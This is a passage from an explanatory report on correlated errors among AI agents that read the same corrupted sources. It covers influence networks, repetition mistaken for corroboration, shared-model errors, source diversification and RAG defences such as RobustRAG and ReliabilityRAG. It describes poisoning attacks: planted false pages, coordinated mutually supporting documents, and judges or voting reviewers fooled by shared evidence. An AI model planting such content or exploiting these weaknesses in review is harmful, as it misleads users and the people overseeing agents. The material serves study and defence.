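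### When influential sources spoil a crowd's judgment

In the examples so far, the agents answer without hearing from one another. Golub and Jackson (2010) studied populations whose members learn from each other. *Networks* (2016), a survey of network economics, describes the model they used. Everyone starts with an estimate and then repeatedly replaces it with a weighted average of the estimates of the people they listen to. If the network is well enough connected, the population converges on a consensus:

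consensus = Σᵢ sᵢ × xᵢ

Here xᵢ is person i's starting estimate and sᵢ is that person's influence. The influences add up to 1. A person's influence is large if many people listen to them, especially if those listeners are influential. Golub and Jackson proved that a growing population converges on the truth only if the influence of its most prominent members shrinks to zero.

For example, suppose that 100 agents and one hub estimate the value of a share that is worth $100. Each ordinary agent gives half its weight to its own estimate and half to the hub's. The hub gives half to its own estimate and divides the other half equally among the ordinary agents. The hub then has half of the total influence, no matter how many agents there are. If the ordinary agents start with an average of $100 and the hub starts at $80, everyone ends up at $90.

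The effective number here is 1 ÷ Σsᵢ², calculated the same way as the effective number of sites in a citation audit. For this population of 101 agents it is about 4, and adding another thousand agents would not raise it above 4.

In this model, a web page has even more influence than a hub that updates its estimate, because the page does not change when its readers disagree with it. If the hub kept its estimate at $80, the others would eventually adopt $80 too. An AI agent usually reads its sources and answers once, rather than averaging over many rounds, but in this example a single round already moves the average to $90. *Finite-time influence systems and the Wisdom of Crowd effect* (2019) analyses populations that stop before reaching a consensus. It finds that the conditions for staying accurate differ from those in the long run, but that groups with outsize influence still matter.

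The theorem applies to AI search because a source's reach doesn't have to shrink as the number of agents grows. For example, running ten times as many copies of an assistant would not change the share of its answers that cite Wikipedia. But the model is too pessimistic in one respect, because its agents can only average what they hear, while a real agent can reject a claim that contradicts other evidence.

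### How repetition passes for corroboration

Several pages that repeat one original add little evidence beyond the original. Suppose a claim initially seems as likely to be true as false, and a page is four times as likely to make the claim if the claim is true as if it is false. After reading one such page, an agent should consider the claim 80% likely. Three independent pages would raise that to 98.5%. If the second and third pages copied the first, the right figure is still 80%, and an agent that counts all three as independent is far too confident.

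*Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (2017) studies people who act one after another, observe earlier choices, and overlook that those choices had common origins. Seeing more of the earlier choices makes their judgments worse, because more of what they see is repetition. In the paper's experiment, learning from others improved accuracy twice as much in sparse networks as in dense ones.

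Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *FinVeriQA*, measured how language models respond to an error in shared evidence. They asked a small model, Mistral-7B, 60 questions about company filings, five times each, and gave it the passage that contained each answer. In a second round, they changed the relevant figure in the passage by 18% to 27%.

| | Original passage | Passage with a false figure |
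|---|---|---|
| Average agreement among the five answers | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Majority answer correct | 50% | 0% |

Agreement stayed about the same while accuracy fell to zero, so a user who treated agreement as a sign of reliability would not have noticed the drop. This drop was almost inevitable, because the true figure was no longer in the passage and the model had nowhere else to look it up. The test was small, and the model was often wrong even when it had the correct passage.

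Rajpurohit and colleagues then compared two automatic checks. One looked for the answer's figure in the passage the model had read, and flagged 35% of the answers based on false figures. The other looked for it in the original passage and flagged 77%. The first check caught only answers with numbers that weren't in the passage the model had read, so it missed those that repeated the false figure. The 77% is a best case because it assumes the checker has a correct copy of the passage.

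More elaborate review can fail for the same reason. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on social-media feeds whose posts were true but suggested an unsupported rumour. Twelve accepted the rumour more than 65% of the time. Acceptance stayed above 50% when five agents took a majority vote, and also when a judge model reviewed their reports, because the judge relied on the same feed.

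Agents do better when only one of them has read the misleading text. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) set up debates among three agents, one of them misinformed. On ethics questions, the probability that the misinformed agent held the wrong answer fell from 53–64% at the start to 31–47% by the third turn. For the other two agents, it rose from 16% to 26–31%. The expected number of wrong agents therefore stayed about the same. The uninformed agents were also less likely to adopt the misinformed agent's answer than an answer from another dissenting agent, which suggests that what they already knew gave them some protection. That protection is weaker when all the agents have read the same corrupted page.

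*The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) describes a case, outside a controlled experiment, in which a group of AI agents came to believe, wrongly, that an automated scorer would read the record of their work. They had found the claim in a document. One agent asserted it, another agreed, and the group built its plans around it. The agents also began to sign their messages, which let them check who had written a claim but not whether the writer had independent evidence for it.

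### Errors from shared models

Agents can also be wrong together because they use the same model, or models with similar training. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that in such cases "systemic failure presents as successful corroboration". An earlier report from the institute, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes this problem from conformity, in which agents reinforce one another's errors instead of judging independently. Either can happen even if every source is correct.

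*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the effect of using similar models, without web search. Nine models from seven developers judged how pairs of sentences were related, such as whether one followed from the other. On 1,000 pairs, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Even unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time. Some of these errors are debatable, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, and people often disagree about such sentences.

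*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer. Across more than 350 models, two models agreed about 60% of the time when both were wrong, according to Gradient Institute's summary. In the study, a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both missed. More accurate models were more alike in their errors.

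Choosing models from different developers may help less than the correlations suggest. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that two models both accept a false claim. If they do so p₁ and p₂ of the time, it is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term depends only on how often each model is wrong, so reducing ρ cannot shrink it. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models with probes, which are simple classifiers that judge a claim from a model's internal activity. The average correlation was 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share was slightly higher for pairs from different families.

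Errors from shared models and errors from shared sources need different tests and remedies. Researchers can detect a shared-model error by giving different models the same correct evidence, as Kohli did, and a shared-source error by keeping the model fixed and changing the evidence, as Rajpurohit and colleagues did. An attacker can choose when to create a shared-source error, and correcting the source usually ends it after a delay. A shared-model error may last until the developer changes the model.

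The two causes also interact, because some models accept planted claims more often than others, as the SearchGEO tests showed. If every agent ran on the same model, a planted claim might mislead almost none of the agents that read it or a large share of them. A mix of models would make the outcome less extreme.

### One source or four at equal exposure

If agents treat agreement as evidence, an attacker might do better with many sources than with one. Usman and Williamson tested this in August 2026 in *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*. Twelve agents with assigned personas spent six rounds posting about platform policies, such as whether to label AI-written content. After the first round, each agent saw five posts per round, one of them from the attacker. The attacker's posts either all came from one account or were split among four. In both cases, the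 agents saw attacking posts 60 times in total.

The researchers measured each agent's opinion on a scale from −3 to +3. In the main group of four models, the four accounts moved opinion 0.057 points further in the attacker's direction than the single account did. In three larger models, the four accounts moved it 0.040 points less than the single account. Neither difference was statistically reliable, so the experiment showed no general advantage for several sources over one. The models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and the questions had no correct answer.

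For an attack on a whole population, one source that many agents read can be about as effective as several that reach the same number in total. SearchGEO, by contrast, found that an attack on Gemini 3 Flash worked better with more fabricated sources, but the model read the agreeing sources together, and adding sources also increased the amount of false text. Usman and Williamson's agents never saw more than one attacking post at a time. Several sources may therefore help an attacker when one agent reads them together, but not when they only divide the same number of views between them.

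### Two false reports that moved share prices

Two earlier cases from finance show how a shared error can move a market. In each, one false report misled many traders at once, although the traders were not using today's AI agents.

In September 2008, a six-year-old *Chicago Tribune* article about the bankruptcy of United Airlines' parent company reappeared on the website of a Florida newspaper. The page did not clearly show the original date, and Google News listed the article as new. An investment research firm then sent a summary to users of Bloomberg terminals. The company's share price fell from about $12 to $3 within minutes, and Nasdaq halted trading in the stock. The story had passed through a newspaper's website, a news index and a financial service, but none of these steps added evidence that it was current.

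The shares recovered most of their value that day but closed 11.2% below the previous day's price. The economists Carvalho, Klagge and Moench later found that the shares took about a week to return to the price that movements in the wider market would have predicted. None of the explanations the economists tested accounted for the delay.

The second case was deliberate. On April 23, 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press, a news agency, and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The main US share indexes fell about 1% within about three minutes, briefly cutting the value of the companies in the S&P 500 by roughly $136 billion. The agency and the White House quickly denied the report, and prices recovered within minutes.

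The $136 billion figure overstates the harm, because most shareholders did not sell before prices recovered, and the buyers gained what the sellers lost. The cases still show that a false report can move prices without persuading a majority, if enough traders sell before others can check the report and buy. In a vote, most of the thousands of traders might have rejected the claim about the White House, but the price fell as soon as some of them sold.

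The different recoveries also suggest that a false claim does less lasting damage when someone with direct knowledge can quickly refute it. Traders could not confirm an airline's financial health as easily as the White House could confirm that the president was safe.

### What turns wrong answers into systemic harm

The earlier scenario, in which a fake financial report sets off selling by trading agents, comes from *AI Agent Traps*, a 2026 Google DeepMind paper by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues. It is one of several "systemic traps", in which an attacker exploits the way agents affect one another. The scenario is not an experimental result, and the paper describes systemic traps as part of "a more theoretical attack surface" that its authors expect to emerge as agents become more common. Franklin made a stronger claim on social media, quoted by The Decoder, that every type of trap has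 documented proof-of-concept attacks.

Franklin and colleagues use the Flash Crash of 2010 as their historical model. It began with a large automated sell order. Fast trading programs passed the contracts back and forth, buyers withdrew, and each price drop led to more selling. The crash did not require false information. A corrupted source could start such a process, but the interaction between traders makes it grow.

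A simple calculation separates the two. Suppose that a false report leads 200 agents to sell, and that each sale lowers the price enough to make an average of m more agents sell. If m is less than 1, then:

total number of sellers = 200 ÷ (1 − m)

There are 400 sellers if m = 0.5 and 2,000 if m = 0.9. If m is 1 or more, selling continues until buyers return, the exchange halts trading or nobody is left to sell. The first 200 sellers depend on how many agents the source reaches and how many of those act on it. The value of m depends on the agents' trading rules and on how many buyers the market has. An agent that never read the false report can still sell, because the price really is falling.

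Agents can also amplify an error by publishing it. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) simulates a network in which an agent can republish a neighbour's claim as an article, which agents elsewhere then find. This feedback spreads an error and makes it look better supported, but it does not always change opinions. When Usman and Williamson let agents read one another's posts, the wording of the posts became slightly more alike in both groups of models. In the larger models, however, reading the posts did not reliably reduce the number of agents that kept an opposing view. The effect may be stronger when agents gain by agreeing, as in the naming game, where a few committed agents at the hubs could convert a population.

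Shared information can cause harm without feedback when many agents compete for something limited. Franklin and colleagues give the example of a signal that sends every agent to the same uncongested road. The signal might be true when the agents read it, and each would be right to take the road if the others did not. Simultaneous errors can also do more harm when help is limited. If a false dosage recommendation makes 1,000 people ill, a poison centre that can handle 50 calls a day could help them all if the cases were spread over a year, but most would have to wait if they all fell ill on the same day.

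Correlation can also reduce harm. Many reports of the same mistake are more likely to attract attention than 1,000 unrelated complaints, and one correction can fix the mistake for everyone. This helps only if the correction comes before people act or if their actions can be reversed. A user who reads a wrong answer about a company's history can learn the truth later, but an agent that has already sold shares cannot simply cancel the sale.

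Researchers also disagree about how much harm counts as systemic. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) reserves the term for failures that could affect a large part of society. By that standard, the fall in one airline's share price would not qualify, although it did more harm than the same mistaken sales would have done if spread over a year.

Premise 6's claim that agents reading the same corrupted evidence make the same errors is therefore well supported, but its claim about extra harm holds only in certain uses. If thousands of people receive the same bad restaurant recommendation, the total harm is mostly the sum of their separate disappointments, unless they all go on the same evening. Extra harm is more likely when agents trade, book scarce places or publish what other agents read, particularly if they act within minutes and without a person checking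 first.

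## Diversifying each agent is not the same as diversifying the population

The usual remedy for dependence on a few sources is to diversify, which can mean two things. Per-agent diversification raises the number of sources each agent reads before answering. Population diversification lowers the overlap between agents, measured here as the average share of one agent's sources that another agent also reads for the same question. If every agent switches from one encyclopedia to the same three websites, each agent has diversified, but the overlap is still 100%.

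The two goals can also conflict when good sources are scarce, because agents that read more of them become more alike. If only ten sources cover a subject and each agent reads m of them at random, the overlap is m ÷ 10. It rises from 10% when agents read one source each to 100% when they read all ten.

### Ten sources and a majority rule

Suppose the ten sources are independent and all start out correct. An attacker then plants the same false claim in some of them. Each agent repeats the claim only if more than half of the sources it reads contain it, so an agent that finds the claim in five of ten sources keeps the true answer. The table shows the share of answers that become false in a large population of agents.

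| Corrupted sources | Every agent reads all ten | Each agent reads one | Each agent reads three at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| 3 | 0% | 30% | 18.3% |
| 4 | 0% | 40% | 33.3% |
| 5 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | 100% | 60% | 66.7% |

Agents that read all ten sources and follow the majority are safe until an attacker corrupts a sixth source, and then they all fail at once. If each agent instead reads one source and the agents are spread evenly over the ten, each corrupted source changes a tenth of the answers, and the attacker has to corrupt all ten to change every answer.

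The mixed design falls between these. There are 120 ways to choose three sources from ten. If three sources are corrupted, 21 of those choices include exactly two of them and one includes all three, so 22 ÷ 120, or 18.3%, of answers are false. Corrupting one source changes no answers, and the attacker must corrupt nine to change every answer. In all three designs, it takes six corruptions to make more than half of the answers false, but the designs differ in how many answers are false before and after that point.

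When all agents read the same three sources, an attacker who knows which three can change every answer by corrupting two of them. When each agent instead reads three sources chosen at random, corrupting two sources changes 6.7% of answers. Each agent reads three sources in both cases, so the difference comes from diversifying the population.

The comparison is different for accidental errors. Suppose each source is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, and each agent reads three sources and follows the majority. Each agent is then wrong 2.8% of the time, whether all agents read the same three sources or each reads a random three. If they all read the same three, they are all wrong together 2.8% of the time, but if they read random threes, that almost never happens. Diversifying the population therefore spreads out the errors without changing the average error rate. Diversifying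 each agent's sources lowers the average, from 10% with one source to 2.8% with three and about 0.015% with ten.

Adding agents cannot average away the errors they share. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), which studies AI agents in financial markets, calls the variation that remains a "floor". In the example, the average correlation between two agents' errors is 1 when all agents read the same three sources and about 0.14 when each reads three chosen at random. However many agents there are, the standard deviation of the share of wrong answers is about 16 percentage points in the first case and 6 in the second.

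Diversifying the population also makes second opinions useful. If each agent reads only one source, a user who asks ten agents with different sources and takes the majority answer is as well protected as a user of one agent that reads all ten sources.

This benefit depends on the agents answering separately. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) compared groups of agents that talked to each other with the same agents working alone. The groups lost more of their diversity of opinion. They also became more extreme instead of compromising, and in 53 runs every agent that held a position finished on the same side.

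#### If one bad source is enough

The majority rule favours agents that read widely. Some of the experiments with planted documents suggest that real agents can be much more credulous, since one false document misled them even when others contradicted it. If a single corrupted source always decided the answer, corrupting one of the ten would change every answer when agents read all ten, 30% of answers when they read three and 10% when they read one. Reading more sources would then make both the average and the worst case worse. Having different agents read different sources would still limit the damage, because agents that never read the corrupted source are unaffected.

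### Banks that diversify into the same assets

Economists have studied the same conflict in banking. Wagner (2010), in *Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises*, showed that diversification makes each bank less likely to fail but makes a systemic crisis more likely. Before the crisis of 2007–09, the prevailing view was that banks would make the whole system safer by diversifying their own portfolios, according to *Systemic Risk* (2019), a review of network research on finance.

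*How dark is the dark side of diversification?* (Cadenas, Gzyl and Park, 2020) restates Wagner's model with two banks and two independent assets. For example, suppose each asset is equally likely to end up worth any amount from $0 to $100, and a bank fails if its portfolio is worth less than $10. The banks can each hold a different asset, or both can hold half of each asset.

| | One asset each | Half of each asset |
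|---|---|---|
| A particular bank fails | 10% | 2% |
| At least one bank fails | 19% | 2% |
| Both banks fail | 1% | 2% |

If one asset falls to $5 and the other is worth $40, both diversified portfolios are worth $22.50, so diversification saves the bank that would have failed. But if the other asset is worth only $12, both portfolios are worth $8.50 and both banks fail, whereas only one would have failed without diversification.

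Whether the banks should diversify depends on how much worse a joint failure is than two separate ones. If one failure on its own costs 1 and a joint failure costs K, the expected cost is 0.18 + 0.01K with one asset each and 0.02K with mixed portfolios. Mixing is better if K is below 18, nine times the cost of two separate failures. Wagner shows more generally that when joint failures bring extra costs, full diversification is no longer desirable, and the best amount may be arbitrarily low.

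*Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale, Rand and colleagues, 2011) extended the problem to systems with more banks and assets. Each bank wants the safest mix of assets for itself, but if every bank chooses a similar mix, many may fail together. A regulator who gives extra weight to multiple failures would therefore want banks to diversify in different ways. The random sets of three in the ten-source example are similar, since each agent reads several sources but few agents read the same set.

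*Network versus portfolio structure in financial systems* (2013) models a system in which some banks hold a common, fully diversified asset and others hold assets of their own. In the model, as extreme losses become more likely, diversification becomes more dangerous and the system benefits more from differences between banks. In the most extreme case the paper considers, spreading money over many assets does not reduce a bank's risk.

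#### Objections to the finance result

Cadenas and colleagues accept Wagner's calculation but dispute what follows from it. Banks and regulators often use value at risk, which estimates the loss that a bank has only a small chance, such as 5%, of exceeding. By that measure, diversification can reduce risk for both the individual banks and the system. They also show that if both banks diversify to the same degree, the probability that the two together fall below their combined threshold stays the same, at 2% in the example. The "dark side" therefore appears only when the number of failed banks matters, and not just the total loss.

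*The two faces of interbank correlation* (Schaeck, Silva Buston and Wagner, 2017) divides the correlation between US bank holding companies' share returns into a part due to diversification and a part specific to banks. Diversification explained much of the correlation, but only the bank-specific part predicted failures. Similarity that results from diversification may therefore be less dangerous than the two-bank model suggests.

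### How far the parallel carries over to beliefs

The basic pattern also holds for agents that follow the majority of their sources. Suppose again that each of the ten sources is independently wrong 10% of the time. Moving every agent from one source to all ten cuts its error rate from 10% to 0.015%, but raises the probability that all the agents are wrong together from one in ten billion to about one in 6,800. As in Wagner's model, each individual becomes safer while a general failure becomes more likely, although here it is still very rare.

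Banks and AI companies also have similar incentives. In *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system*, Goodhart and Wagner (2012) argue that a bank ignores the risk it creates for other banks when it becomes more like them. They add that rules requiring "best practice" could lead every bank to assess risk in the same way and react identically to a shock. An AI company looking for the best sources for its own users likewise has little reason to avoid the sources its rivals use. However, companies may still use different sources without planning to. In the citation audits, competing systems mostly cited different pages for the same question.

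Several of the model's assumptions about banks do not apply to agents. A bank cannot ignore an asset after it has lost its value, because the portfolio's return is an average over all its assets, but an agent can reject a claim that its other sources contradict. Losses in the model are also accidental, whereas an attacker chooses which sources to corrupt, so the average reliability of the sources is a poor predictor of the outcome.

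Unlike agents that read the same sources, banks also pass losses on to each other. A bank in trouble may have to sell assets quickly, which lowers their price and hurts every other bank that holds them. *Systemic Risk* reports evidence that this channel matters more in practice than direct debts between banks. An agent that believes a false page does not make other agents more likely to be misled, unless it publishes the claim where they will find it.

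A false belief does no harm until someone acts on it, and a correction can remove it completely, whereas a bank that has lost money needs new money. Agents with different sources can also discover the problem, because their answers will disagree.

### Copied facts, shared indexes and sole experts

The ten-source example assumes that the sources are independent, but websites often repeat one original. If six of the ten took a fact from the same news agency, an error by the agency would corrupt all six. Every answer would then be false if agents read all ten sources, compared with 60% if they read one each and 66.7% if they each read three at random. If the agency and each of the other four sources were independently wrong 10% of the time, an agent that read all ten would also be wrong 10% of the time, the same as an agent that read one, and all the agents that read all ten would be wrong at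 the same time.

*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a measure of such dependence for AI reviewers that vote on risky actions, such as deleting a copy of a database. The measure, called the "structural epistemic cut", is the smallest number of separate faults that can reach enough reviewers to approve the action. If two reviewers must both approve and each uses a different interface, the cut appears to be two, but it is one if both interfaces read the same database. Discovering a shared origin can lower the cut but never raise it. Adding reviewers cannot raise it either if the required number of approvals stays the same.

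He and Yu simulated three reviewers, two of whom had to approve an action. When all three used the same faulty evidence, they approved an unsafe action in 97.3% of cases if they were copies of one model and 96.8% if they were three different models. When copies of one model used separate evidence, only one piece of which was faulty, they approved it in 6.7% of cases. Separate evidence also raised disagreement among the reviewers from 26% to 91%, which would have warned an operator. He and Yu set the reviewers' failure probabilities themselves and left out any weakness shared by copies of a model, so their results illustrate the argument without testing real models.

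Their proposed test for real models includes a task in which a monitoring service wrongly reports that nobody is using a database, while the network traffic and the database's own transaction record show active users. A web agent would have similarly separate evidence if it used a court record, a company's accounts and an interview, rather than three articles based on one press release.

#### One index behind different agents

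Agents can also read different pages that they all find through one search index. Slashdot's *Thursday's Bing API Outage Took Down DuckDuckGo, Copilot, and ChatGPT Search* quotes Ars Technica as saying that the Bing outage of May 2024 took down most of the major alternatives to Google. Spreading searches across several of those alternatives therefore did not protect people from the outage.

Other indexes may also supply many AI companies. *Brave Sells Its Search Index To AI* (Manic, 2026) relays a *New York Times* claim that Brave, which has its own browser and search engine, copied 30 billion pages and sold them to AI companies. If agents share an index, an error in its ranking or stored copies can reach all of them, even if they normally read different sites.

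Using several indexes helps only if they do not fail for the same reason. In November 2026, a small co-operative's chat assistant was collecting results from several search engines without using their official paid services. In the support ticket *Web search*, inference-bot (2026) reports that Brave's results contained only unusable links and DuckDuckGo returned a challenge page instead of results. Both engines, though separate, had measures against automated copying.

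#### A question only one source can answer

For some questions, diversification means adding worse sources. A drug's manufacturer may be the only one that knows which batches it has recalled. Suppose that, on such yes-or-no questions, its website is right 99% of the time and nine other sites are each independently right 60% of the time.

| What agents read | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer's website | 99% |
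| All ten sites, with equal weight and ties decided at random | 81% |
| One site each, spread evenly | 64% |

If every agent relies on the manufacturer's site, corrupting that site would mislead all of them. But the majority answer of all ten sources would be more accurate only if the site were wrong more than 23% of the time. If the population needs protection, guarding the site or checking it against older copies would be better than consulting the other nine sources, whose answers are guesses.

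Experiments with mixed groups of agents support the same conclusion. In *Collective Intelligence or Collective Error?*, Das and Roy (2026) combined models from four families and varied how much influence each agent had. Mixing models brought only modest and inconsistent gains. Accuracy improved much more when the more competent agents had greater influence, and the group did worse when influence was concentrated on less competent agents. Das and Roy tested agents rather than web sources, but a poorly informed source can mislead in the same way if agents give it the same weight as better ones.

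### When scattered errors are worth having

The design with the lowest average error rate is best if each wrong answer harms only its own user. But when errors do extra harm by coinciding, as they can in markets, it may be worth accepting a higher error rate to make them less likely to coincide.

The table uses the ten-source example to show how large that extra harm has to be. It compares agents that read all ten sources with agents that read one each, assuming that sources fail independently. The last column shows how many times worse a general failure must be than the same number of scattered errors for reading one source each to be the better choice. For simplicity, it counts all errors by single-source agents as scattered.

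| Probability that a source is wrong | Agent wrong with one source | All agents wrong with ten sources | Extra harm needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.015% | about 680 times |
| 20% | 20% | 0.64% | about 31 times |
| 30% | 30% | 4.7% | about 6 times |
| 40% | 40% | 17% | about 2.4 times |

When sources are good and independent, accepting more errors to keep them scattered across agents is rarely worthwhile, because reading widely prevents nearly all errors, including those that most agents would make at once. Scattering errors becomes more attractive when sources are poor or when many share an origin. If they share an origin, reading more of them does little to lower the error rate but still makes agents' errors coincide. Scattering is also more attractive if an attacker can corrupt most of the sources, but if the attacker can corrupt only a few, the case for each agent reading all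 ten is stronger.

The harm also depends on how the answers are used. If a group decides by majority, false answers from up to half of the agents leave the decision unchanged, but an error shared by all of them reverses it. A rare shared error may still be the better risk if people could correct it before anyone acts on it.

The two kinds of diversification conflict less as the number of good sources grows. If 100 equally good, independent sources covered a subject, each agent could read ten at random and share only one, on average, with any other agent. Each would be as accurate as the agents that read all ten sources in the original example, and an attacker would have to corrupt more than half of the 100 to change most of the answers.

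## What diversification defences achieve and what they cost in accuracy

The ten-source examples assumed that an agent follows the majority of its sources, but models do not reliably do this. In the experiment by Zhan and colleagues, three false passages out of ten made 55.8% of verdicts wrong, almost as many as five did (57.9%). A majority rule would have ignored the three. Reading more sources therefore protects an agent only if something also limits each source's influence on the answer.

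Researchers have tested several such limits. A defence that stops an attack may also remove good information, so the tests need to measure accuracy both under attack and when nobody is attacking (clean accuracy). Most defences also need more computation.

### Blocking user-generated sites

The simplest defence is to keep agents from reading pages that strangers can edit. Zhang and colleagues blocked eight user-generated sites, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, from Co-STORM's search results and ran their 176 questions again. Blocking these sites stops their attack completely, because every page they altered was on one of them.

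| Co-STORM, average per question | All sites allowed | User-generated sites blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Pages retrieved | 12.5 | 10.2 |
| Citations in the report | 14.9 | 12.9 |
| Words in the report | 547 | 514 |
| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.30 | 4.26 |
| Difference in content between sources | 0.604 | 0.585 |

The agent ran no extra searches to replace the blocked pages. The defence therefore needs almost no computing, but it reduces the agent's set of sources instead of diversifying it.

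The quality score barely fell, but Zhang and colleagues believe the true loss is larger. A model produced the score by grading coverage, novelty, relevance and depth, and they argue that the score mostly reflects how well the agent's language model writes up whatever material it has. Their measure of difference between sources compares meaning, so it misses much of what distinguishes a customer's first-hand account from a company's help page. Both objections are plausible. A report on cancelling an internet contract can be fluent and well organized but lack advice that only former customers post. A better test would be to have people follow the advice and record whether it worked.

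The blocklist would also miss open sites that are not on it, such as Baijiahao and SMZDM. Liu and colleagues found that anyone with a phone number could open an account on these and other heavily cited sites.

An operator could instead cap the number of pages an agent takes from any one site. Zhang and colleagues did not test a cap, but their results suggest it would do little. With Co-STORM, altering one page was about three-quarters as effective as altering a whole online community, and an agent limited to one page from that community would still read an altered page.

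### Answering from each page separately

Another approach keeps all the pages but has the model read them separately, so that a false page cannot affect how it interprets the others. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, introduced a system of this kind called RobustRAG. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation.) With ten retrieved passages, its keyword version works as follows:

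1. The model answers the question ten times, using a different passage each time. It replies "I don't know" if the passage does not help.
2. A program extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each keyword.
3. The program discards keywords whose count is below a threshold. If n passages produced an actual answer, the threshold is 0.2n or 3, whichever is smaller.
4. The model answers the question again, using only the remaining keywords.

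Suppose eight passages each yield an answer to the question of which mountain is highest. Seven answers contain "Everest" and one contains "Fuji". "Fuji" drops out because its count of one is below the threshold of 1.6. A second version of RobustRAG combines the passages while the model writes, by adding up the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word when given each passage separately.

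A single passage can raise a keyword's count by only one, however persuasive its text. This lets Xiang and colleagues work out every answer an attacker could cause by controlling one passage. Certified accuracy is the share of questions for which all those answers are correct. This is simple to check for multiple-choice questions, because one false vote cannot overturn a correct option that leads by at least two votes among the nine untouched passages.

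The table shows their results for the model Llama 2 7B with ten passages. The certified figures allow for one corrupted passage.

| Task | Clean accuracy, ordinary system | Clean accuracy, RobustRAG | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| News questions, multiple choice | 79% | 78% | 69% |
| News questions, short answer | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| Google search questions, short answer | 57% | 56% | 31% |
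| Biographies, scored from 0 to 100 | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 |

Certified accuracy is a guaranteed minimum, and actual attacks did less harm than it allows for. When one passage contained a false claim, the ordinary system's accuracy on short-answer news questions fell from 61% to 9%, while RobustRAG's stayed at 64%. In tests with another model, Mistral 7B, the keyword version of RobustRAG took 1.6 to 3.7 times as long as an ordinary system.

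This method is weaker on biographies because a list of keywords is enough to name a mountain but leaves out most of the information needed for a longer answer.

#### Keeping the pages that agree

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) avoids that loss by using the separate answers only to choose pages. It also answers from each page in turn and drops pages that produce "I don't know". A small language model then checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system finds the largest set of pages whose answers do not contradict one another, preferring higher-ranked pages in a tie, and gives the full text of those pages to the main model.

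They compared this method with RobustRAG and an ordinary system, using GPT-4o-mini and ten search results. In the attacked case, the top result contained a false claim.

| | News: clean | News: attacked | Search questions: clean | Search questions: attacked | Biographies: clean | Biographies: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary system | 77% | 45% | 66.6% | 58.6% | 81.0 | 75.2 |
| RobustRAG | 71% | 67% | 60.4% | 58.0% | 61.2 | 60.9 |
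| ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 66.0% | 64.2% | 80.1 | 79.3 |

ReliabilityRAG lost at most one point of accuracy when there was no attack, and it performed best under attack in all three tests. On the search questions and biographies, RobustRAG was less accurate than the ordinary system even under attack. With Mistral 7B, ReliabilityRAG took 0.61 seconds per question, compared with 0.17 for an ordinary system, mostly because it generates separate answers.

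*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports less favourable results for RobustRAG on similar search questions. Compared with an ordinary system, RobustRAG's clean accuracy was six points higher with Mistral 7B (67% against 61%) but 19 points lower with Vicuna 7B (48% against 67%). A defence's effect on clean accuracy with one model is therefore a poor guide to its effect with another.

*Consistency Is the Attack Surface* (2026) tested RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG against coordinated poisoning, in which planted documents support one another. Both defences left the attack success rate at 51.2% and reduced clean accuracy to 21.6%. Some other defences in the test kept clean accuracy at about 30%.

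### When false pages outnumber useful ones

Like the majority rule, all these methods rely on true pages outnumbering false ones. If six of ten pages make the same false claim, ReliabilityRAG keeps those six and removes the four correct ones. The contradiction checker detects that the two groups disagree, but it cannot determine which is right.

Shen and colleagues prove that, with a perfect contradiction checker, their method keeps exactly the genuine pages if fewer than half the pages are corrupted. The proof assumes that genuine pages agree with each other and contradict the false ones. For an imperfect checker, their proof covers only cases with many pages, of which at most a fifth are corrupted. In simulations, the method worked until about three of ten pages or seven of 20 were corrupted. RobustRAG's certified accuracy falls to zero when five of ten passages are corrupted.

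Tan and colleagues designed a defence with an even lower limit, whose guarantee covers only one corrupted page out of eight retrieved. The defence examines every group of three pages and looks for the meaning that most groups share. The guarantee requires more than half of the 56 possible groups to contain no corrupted page. One corrupted page leaves 35 clean groups, but two leave only 20.

An attacker may need far fewer than half of the pages, because many search results do not help to answer the question. In the data that Shen and colleagues collected from Google, the correct answer appeared word for word in an average of 26% of the results for news questions, and in 31% and 19% for two other sets of questions. Other pages may have given the answer in different words. But if only two or three pages out of ten are useful, three matching false pages could be enough to win the vote.

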